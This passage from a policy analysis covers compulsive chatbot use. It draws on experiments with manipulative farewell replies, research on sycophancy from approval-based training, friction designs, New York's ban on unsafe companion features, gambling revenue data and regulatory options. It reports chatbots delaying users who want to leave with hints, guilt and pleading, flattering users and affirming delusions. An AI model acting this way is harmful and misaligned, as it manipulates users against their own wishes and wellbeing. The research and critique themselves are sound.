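People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Hints of one more thing made them curious, while more forceful replies provoked anger and short retorts. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one person who, after the chatbot "grabbed" them, offered to talk again after 8 pm.

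In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. It was also the only tactic with both a large effect and no sign of a backlash. User complaints may therefore reveal the crude tactics but not the most effective one.

These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's reply can delay someone who has decided to leave, but weaker evidence about compulsive use. The participants were paid volunteers who had no existing attachment to Jessie and said goodbye when told to. Nobody measured whether they used chatbots more the following week. If the largest effect held every time for someone who said goodbye five times a day, it would add about seven minutes a day, but people might learn to ignore the trick.

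A companion app could find out by removing these replies for a random half of its users for several months.

### Flattery and training on approval

Flattery can make every part of a conversation more attractive, not just the end. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If those people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users.

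Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation at Meta. They used an automated judge to grade the replies in three datasets in which people had compared replies. For each dataset, they took the share of cases in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

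People's preference for agreement was therefore weak overall, and often strongest where agreement was justified, such as when the user had a fact right. But Chatbot Arena also had a gap of 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The preference seems to depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

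Training can give even a weak preference a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when flattering replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose three of a model's ten possible replies are flattering, including the two with the highest scores. A model trained to favour those two would flatter every time, although most of its original replies did not.

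*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for wellbeing, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. It also describes a more dangerous result, in which a chatbot goes from emotionally supporting a frightened user to agreeing with their delusions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A companion chatbot that remembers a user's views may therefore be less likely to challenge them.

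None of this research measured whether flattery makes people use chatbots compulsively. It also looked at agreement with users, so it does not show that training on approval produces pleading farewells. A developer could cause those in other ways, for example by writing a clingy character or training a model to maximise conversation length.

### Adding friction to each reply

Designers can also make a chatbot take more effort to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles that applied to every exchange with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each obstacle, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI.

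| Version of the chatbot | Average messages sent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.1 |
| Replies are limited to one sentence | 6.0 |
| The user must draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 3.5 |
| The chatbot only asks questions | 3.4 |
| Requests must have at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the request | 3.4 |
| The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | No increase |
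| The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | No increase |

All six obstacles increased the workload and the time people took. The task took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with the 20-word minimum. People took longer with every obstacle than when writing without AI. The obstacles also made people feel that the writing was more their own, and most helped them remember it better.

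The one-sentence limit had a result similar to the roulette wheel's. Each reply gave people less, so they asked for more replies. The same limit on a companion chatbot might shorten each message but lead people to spend more of the evening chatting.

Some participants got around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new requests. People who feel unable to stop would have even more reason to look for workarounds.

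Chen and Gero were trying to reduce thoughtless reliance on AI in writing, not to make people use it less. They rejected long waits before each reply because these seemed punitive in a short exchange, though they thought delays might suit a product meant to discourage use. The study lasted about an hour per person and included no companion chatbots, so it is better evidence about how people adapt to friction than about whether friction would help someone with a compulsive habit.

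### A chatbot that ends the conversation

A chatbot could bring an evening's conversation to a natural close, whereas a slot machine can only stop. The chatbot could answer a question without asking another, finish a scene instead of leaving a cliffhanger, or suggest a good place to stop as the user's chosen bedtime approaches.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, recommends "ease of exit", which means letting conversations end naturally and not using emotional replies to prolong them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) observes that current platforms treat relationships with AI as indefinite and don't consider how they might end. Its analysis of online communities suggests that people find closure more easily when they end the relationship themselves and the ending is clear.

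Existing models can already let users leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI companions, includes a test conversation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite consistently respects a user's wish to leave. In the Jessie experiment, people who received the neutral goodbye stayed for only 16 seconds on average.

But a polite reply to a goodbye helps only users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues looked for farewells in records from three chatbots and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, although the share rose above half in some of the longest. Someone who can't stop may never say goodbye, so the chatbot would sometimes have to bring up stopping first.

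The chatbot would need to wind down the conversation honestly. A companion that claimed to be tired to get the user to leave would be faking an emotion, as it would be if it pleaded with them to stay. Gradually shortening the replies could also backfire, given what happened with the one-sentence limit. Plainly suggesting a stop and offering to save the story for another day seems the most promising version to test. As with enforced breaks, the chatbot should not wind down a conversation with someone in danger.

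Users can dismiss a chatbot's suggestion to stop like any other reminder, and the gambling evidence gives little reason to expect most people to follow it. The suggestion may still have an advantage over a timer, because the chatbot can wait until the conversation reaches an end, while a timer usually interrupts it. A trial should compare these suggestions with timed reminders.

### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

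Some legislators want to prohibit manipulative features instead of waiting for companies to remove them. Tobey and colleagues report that ten of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots described earlier impose stricter duties for minors. These duties generally include taking reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against features designed to maximise engagement, such as points or rewards.

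New York was one of the two exceptions until Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to under-18s. Some concern content, such as encouragement of self-harm or sexually explicit material. Others concern the features discussed here:

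| Feature | Does the law ban it for minors? |
|---|---|
| Pleading or guilt when the user leaves | Yes, as "emotional appeals" |
| Flattery | Yes, if outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" |
| Unprompted questions about feelings | Yes, if they go beyond a direct response to the user |
| Recalling personal matters | Yes, if the user shared them over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
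| "I want to say one more thing" | Unclear, because it need not express any emotion |
| Streaks, notifications and paid extras | Not named |

The law also bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails, which a streak would not normally do. The attorney general can extend the law to other features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law therefore restricts what a chatbot writes more strictly than the game-like devices around it. It may also not cover the farewell tactic that kept people longest.

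It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses", so it can cover general assistants as well as companions. Chatbots for customer service, research and technical help are exempt, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Businesses' internal tools are also exempt.

The ban also affects adults, because an operator may offer the banned features only after checking that the user is not a minor, and the user's own word is not enough. Operators must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

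### The objection that warmth helps

Critics say the law would remove much of what makes chatbots useful to children. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the remark could count as encouragement or as illegal flattery. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut bar the next, the memory rule might stop the chatbot from warning the child.

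Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The Business Council of New York State made a similar complaint about an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Both groups represent businesses that the law would restrict, but the peanut example follows from the law's text, which makes no exception for using a personal detail to protect the child.

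An earlier wording published by the New York State Senate banned flattery only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety. The final text drops that condition and applies to outputs "at any point" during an interaction, so a single compliment might break the law. California's new law instead requires companies to take reasonable measures, assess risks and submit to independent audits.

The wider objection also has some merit. Research that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. In the month-long ChatGPT experiment described earlier, people who used the engaging voice were less lonely than text users with the same daily use. If a chatbot gave a distressed teenager only bare facts, the teenager might turn to a less careful service.

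Training a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 when the user had stated a belief. A reply that comforts a lonely user may therefore also contain bad advice.

But a chatbot can be warm without trying to stop people from leaving. Flourish offers emotional support, and none of its 200 replies to a goodbye was manipulative. A narrower law could ban chatbots from using guilt, threats or withheld information when a user tries to leave, while still letting them praise a child or remember an allergy. Regulators could check compliance with the method De Freitas and colleagues used, sending each app a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies. This law would also be easier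 to justify for adults, since most of them would not choose to keep anything it bans.

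## Company incentives and enforcement

A gambling operator earns less when a limit works, and people may spend less time with a chatbot that lets them leave easily. Companies usually decide how a tool looks, when it takes effect and what happens next, so whether it works can depend on who runs it. For example, Norsk Tipping used its records of heavy losses to identify customers to phone about cutting down, while other operators use such records to pick out VIPs.

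### Revenue from the heaviest gamblers

In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) measured how much British online operators rely on the customers who spend the most. They analysed records from about 139,000 accounts at seven operators for the year ending in June 2019. These operators had 85.5% of the licensed online betting market and 37.5% of the market for online slots, casino games and bingo.

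The researchers ranked customers by how much they staked, not how much they lost. About one customer in ten finished the year ahead, and other customers' losses paid for those winnings. Ranking customers by losses would have made the top group appear to provide more than 100% of revenue.

| Customers, ranked by total stakes | Minimum staked in the year | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|---|
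| Top 1% | £70,176 | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | £4,568 | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | – | 0.5% |

Given the average losses in the study, these shares imply that customers in the top 1% lost about £10,300 each, while those in the bottom half lost about £3 each. A tool that halved the losses of the top 1% would cost the operators nearly a fifth of their revenue. If everyone in the bottom half quit, the operators would lose 0.5% of their revenue. Operators therefore stand to lose much more money by protecting heavy gamblers than by protecting light ones.

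Other businesses also depend on their best customers, though usually less. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers accounted for 67% of sales on average.

Some of these customers are rich, so heavy gambling does not prove harm. But £10,300 was about a third of the median British household's disposable income at the time. The figures are also per account rather than per person, so they may understate some customers' losses.

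This dependence can change. According to British regulator figures cited by Forrest and McHale, one major operator cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, although the regulator did not define the term. The largest operators' revenue fell by about 16% even though they had more active accounts.

Forrest and McHale suggest two reasons: tougher enforcement and the prospect of stricter laws. Penalties between 2017 and March 2023 totalled £188 million, which is small compared with the £6.4 billion that online gamblers lost in a single year, so the prospect of new laws may have mattered more.

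### The same duty under different operators

In the German state of Hesse, the law requires gambling halls to exclude people who show signs of addiction. For *Multi-venue exclusion program and early detection of problem gamblers*, Hayer, Brosowski and Meyer (2020) sent test players to 64 of the state's 750 halls to see whether staff complied. Staff responded appropriately to signs of problem gambling in only 7% of cases. In 28% of the halls, test players on the exclusion list could still gamble.

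The researchers attribute these failures to a conflict between making a profit and protecting players, but the visits did not test that explanation. The test players were students (Hayer and Meyer, 2019, a conference paper with the same title), and staff may have found a student on a single visit less worrying than a regular who loses money every day. The failure to enforce existing exclusions is harder to excuse, because enforcing them required only an identity check.

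German casinos and gambling halls have the same duty to exclude people who seem to be at risk of addiction or gambling beyond their means. Meyer (2025), in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*, examined the national exclusion register for 2024. Operators or relatives had imposed 5,666 exclusions at casinos (11.1% of the casinos' total) but only 630 at gambling halls (0.7% of the halls' total), although the halls had many more exclusions overall.

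Meyer suggests that ownership may explain the gap, because the state runs nearly half of Germany's casinos while the halls are private. History may also matter, as imposed exclusions have existed at casinos since 1981 and most halls joined the national register only in 2021. The register does not separate exclusions by relatives from those by operators, so it can't show how often casinos or halls acted on their own.

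Obstacles other than profit also keep staff from intervening. Meyer cites research in which staff avoided approaching regulars because they knew them personally or feared a confrontation, and some lacked the necessary skills. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a 2023 review of venue employees' efforts to reduce harm, found little evidence that those efforts work. Stricter enforcement could therefore make staff approach more people without making those conversations useful.

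### Individual choice or duties on suppliers

Supporters of the responsible-gambling model believe that adults should decide for themselves how much to gamble, helped by accurate information and tools. Its best-known version is the Reno model, which Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer published in 2004. Supporters of a public-health model want governments to act on what companies sell and how they sell it. Livingstone, in a document tabled in the parliament of Victoria, Australia, describes the difference as one between regulating individual behaviour and regulating "systems, products and environment".

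A 2019 paper in *The Lancet* intensified the dispute. In *Gambling Control and Public Health: Let's Be Really Honest*, Abbott (2020) says the paper complained that policy focuses on individuals and does too little about the corporate causes of harm.

Replying to the *Lancet* paper in *Gambling Control and Public Health*, Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski (2020) argue that addiction lies in a person's relationship with an activity, not in the activity itself. They report that about 0.6% of Americans have a gambling disorder, that this share has stayed roughly constant since the 1970s despite a huge expansion of gambling, and that most of those affected had earlier mental health problems. They conclude that restricting gambling would limit many people's freedom to protect a few, and that the same reasoning could justify restrictions on sugar or video games. Under their model, gamblers share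 responsibility with governments, which must protect consumers, and with operators, which must put safeguards in place.

The best argument on the other side is that operators have a conflict of interest. They design the games, see each customer's losses and earn more when someone loses control. Hancock and Smith (2017) argue that the Reno model has given governments a justification for weak regulation. Orford, commenting on their paper, adds that the model treats the industry as a disinterested partner in public health. *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, a 2021 analysis of the slogan, describes a wider concern that limit-setting tools and awareness campaigns distract from the industry's efforts to recruit and retain gamblers.

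The British revenue figures support part of each case. Half of the customers lost about £3 a year on average, which is hard to reconcile with the *Lancet* paper's claim that there is no evidence of a safe level of gambling. But most of the money comes from a small group, and the fact that most people gamble safely is weak evidence that this group is protected.

The steady rate of gambling disorder is weak evidence for leaving products alone, because people can suffer harm without having a disorder and better treatment could hide a rise in new cases. If people with earlier mental health problems are especially vulnerable, that is also a reason to protect them.

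The evidence on gambling tools favours placing duties on suppliers, at least where losses are large. Prompts to set a limit did not measurably reduce losses, while the Dutch block on deposits appears to have reduced them. The objection about freedom is still a good reason to allow exceptions, as the Dutch rule does.

The break reminders and optional timers in chatbots follow the responsible-gambling model, since they leave the product alone and ask users to control themselves.

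### Who pays for the research

Shaffer and his co-authors disclose extensive links to the gambling industry. Blaszczynski's funders include the betting company Sportsbet and the slot-machine maker Aristocrat, and Shaffer's research division has received money from the betting companies DraftKings and GVC. The paper still declares no conflict of interest, which most readers would dispute. But the funding doesn't make the paper's argument wrong, and anyone can check its claims about gambling disorder against population surveys.

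Critics of the industry can have competing interests too. Meyer has received research grants from several gambling providers and from German ministries. Shaffer and colleagues suspect that some critics' moral objections to gambling influence their conclusions.

Michael Auer and Niklas Hopfgartner, whose studies of messages, limits and breaks appear throughout the gambling evidence above, have worked for neccton, which sells the Mentor tracking system. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about their favourable findings, but they have also published unfavourable ones, such as that almost all players kept playing after a pop-up. Paf also helped to fund the trial that found no benefit from its own limit prompts. Findings that go against a funder's interests deserve more trust than favourable ones, which need independent replication.

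Industry influence probably does more damage by limiting the questions researchers can ask than by making their studies dishonest. Companies have good reason to support a trial of a new pop-up, but little reason to support one that removes their most profitable game. Important evidence can therefore be missing even if every published study is honest.

Companies can also attach conditions to their data. The operators in Forrest and McHale's study did not allow separate analyses of individual companies or let the researchers share the records. As a result, the study can't show which operator depends most on heavy gamblers, and outsiders can't check the calculations.

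The *Lancet Public Health* commission on gambling recommends a rapid end to industry funding of research, treatment and policy work, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG experts join call for urgent global action on gambling harms*. A compulsory levy could replace this money, if an independent body chose the projects. Researchers would still need a legal right to the data, because paying a levy wouldn't require an operator to share its records. Chatbots present the same problem, because only the company can see how people use the product over months.

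### How chatbot companies earn money

Whether heavy use is profitable for a chatbot company depends on how it charges. Each reply uses computing power, so under a flat subscription a heavy user costs more but pays the same:

profit per subscriber = monthly fee − (cost per hour × hours)

With advertising, income also rises with use:

profit per user = (advertising income per hour − cost per hour) × hours

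Suppose that a chatbot costs 10 cents an hour to run, and that the company can either charge $20 a month or earn 15 cents an hour from advertising. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentives differ:

| Monthly profit | 10 hours of use | 100 hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $19.00 | $10.00 |
| Advertising | $0.50 | $5.00 |

Companies can lose money on subscribers who are heavy users. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected.

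A company that charges a flat fee still profits from attachment, because someone who can't bear to lose a companion will keep renewing. Short text messages also cost much less to answer than long programming tasks, so a compulsive companion user may be quite profitable. Paid extras strengthen the incentive, since the company earns more each time an attached user buys one.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that companion chatbot companies are increasingly turning to advertising, which rewards them, like social media companies, for keeping people on the platform. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT but said it did not optimise for time spent. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, partly because advertising would create an incentive to increase use.

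Outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that it isn't trying to maximise use. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) are sceptical of Altman's assurance that ChatGPT could act like a friend if users wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal without lengthening conversations, but the goal still gives it a reason to build features that bring people back every day.

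The evidence on incentives is much weaker for chatbots than for gambling. Bernstein and Fraser et al. both argue that companies profit from dependence, but neither gives revenue figures. Chatbots have no equivalent of the British gambling data, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of their income comes from people who have tried to cut down. Their argument is strongest for apps that rely on advertising or paid extras, and weakest for general assistants that mainly sell subscriptions for work.

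### Who writes and enforces the rules

Fraser and colleagues compare three ways of regulating companion chatbots. Legislators write the rules in New York and California, while OpenAI writes its own. In Australia, the industry drafts a code that the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, must approve and can enforce with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

They consider OpenAI's measures on emotional reliance and distress the most advanced of the three. But outsiders have little way of checking how consistently OpenAI applies them, and no one can force the company to keep them.

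They prefer Australia's approach, which combines industry knowledge with legal force. Its code requires complaint channels, annual compliance reports and dedicated safety staff. It also covers websites that distribute AI models, so it may apply to some models that people run on their own computers. However, the code mainly targets harmful content, such as pornography and encouragement of self-harm, so a company could probably comply even if people stayed up all night using its chatbot.

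One of the three authors has a disclosed honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator, which is relevant to the paper's preference for the Australian approach.

### Usage data, outside trials and audits

Bernstein proposes requiring companies to report companion chatbots' harmful effects and changes in how people use them, including hours of use. Companies already collect much of this information, so the cost should be modest. California's law requires much narrower reports on how providers respond to suicidal users and how often they refer users to crisis services.

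Useful figures would include the shares of time and revenue that come from the heaviest users, how much use happens late at night and how often people cancel timers they set themselves. Average hours would show little about heavy use, just as the average gambling loss shows little about the top 1%. Companies should count people instead of accounts where possible, because the Dutch loss figures per account were so misleading. Regulators would also need surveys about lost sleep and failed attempts to stop.

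Usage data can reveal a pattern without showing what causes it. A regulator could therefore require the largest companies to let independent researchers test a feature on randomly chosen users. The researchers would need the right to choose which outcomes to measure and to publish the result, without restrictions like those the British gambling operators imposed. Participants should also know what data they are sharing, because a trial that covered intimate conversations could itself cause harm.

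Audits can show whether a company's tools work as it claims. The test visits in Hesse are a good model, because a gambling hall can have complete training records and still ignore its customers. An auditor could set a chatbot timer and try to cancel it, lock an account and try to open another, or ask for a break and see whether the app still sends notifications.

A company might recognise test accounts and treat them differently, so auditors would also need samples of real usage data and the targets that product teams use to decide whether to keep a feature. Team bonuses that depend on daily visits would be better evidence of what the company optimises for than a public statement.

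### Paying for harm

Legal liability makes harm expensive for the company. In 2011, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a casino had to compensate a player for his losses because it had lifted his self-exclusion without properly checking whether he was still at risk. A chatbot company that reopened a locked account too early could be liable in a similar way.

Bernstein points to the first trial over social media addiction, a case about product design in which an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for harm to a young user. California's law on companion chatbots also lets people who suffer harm sue for damages.

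Lawsuits have serious limits as a form of enforcement. Fraser and colleagues note that they take time and money and cause stress, which is likely to deter people who are already struggling. It may also be hard to prove that a chatbot caused someone's isolation, since lonely people are more likely to seek one out. It is much easier to prove that a company ignored a lock or a spending limit.

Fraser and colleagues want companies to have a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. This would cover manipulative features that legislators hadn't anticipated. But companies would not know exactly what they had to do, and some might avoid lawsuits by refusing emotional conversations altogether. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for a precise list of requirements, as happened with Britain's online safety law, and warn that such a list can become a box-ticking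 exercise. A sensible compromise would combine a few exact duties, such as honouring locks, with a general duty that courts apply to serious cases.

### Approval before sale

Bernstein would go further and regulate companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot had adequate safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. A regulator would then monitor the product and could recall it if it proved unsafe. A recall could mean a remote update that disables the harmful feature. App stores could remove products from foreign companies that refused to comply.

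A company that makes its chatbot less compelling may lose users to a rival. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. Norsk Tipping could lengthen its breaks with less of this risk because it is a monopoly.

Approval would be difficult in practice. Compulsive use can take months to develop, so a month-long trial like the ChatGPT experiment could miss it. Companies also update chatbots often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new trial. Slow approval might keep out small companies with safer products while existing products stayed on the market.

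Bernstein also argues that proposals to ban companion chatbots for children amount to recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer design. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, while these proposals would remove a whole category before anyone had tested each product. A sudden recall could also distress users who are attached to their chatbots, as Replika's changes did. Requiring approval seems easiest to justify for new companion products aimed at children, where the risks are greatest and few existing users would lose anything.

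### The case against copying social-media rules

Ambrose (2026) opposes much of this approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund, published the report. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying flawed social-media rules, and opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users, warning labels and legal time limits. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules.

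Ambrose's main alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a device as belonging to a child, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. Parents could also set time limits themselves. The flag would protect adults' privacy much better than universal identity checks.

Research on gambling and gaming supports some of Ambrose's scepticism. Warnings rarely change behaviour much, and China's legal limits on gaming time did not measurably reduce heavy gaming overall. But the report also recommends digital literacy and industry self-regulation, and the gambling research casts doubt on those too. Gamblers who learned that slot machines were random often kept playing as before, and staff in Hesse rarely acted even when the law required it.

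Like other opt-in tools, the child flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, though device makers could get more parents to use it by asking about a child's age during setup. Auditors could test chatbot apps on flagged devices to check whether companies respect the flag.
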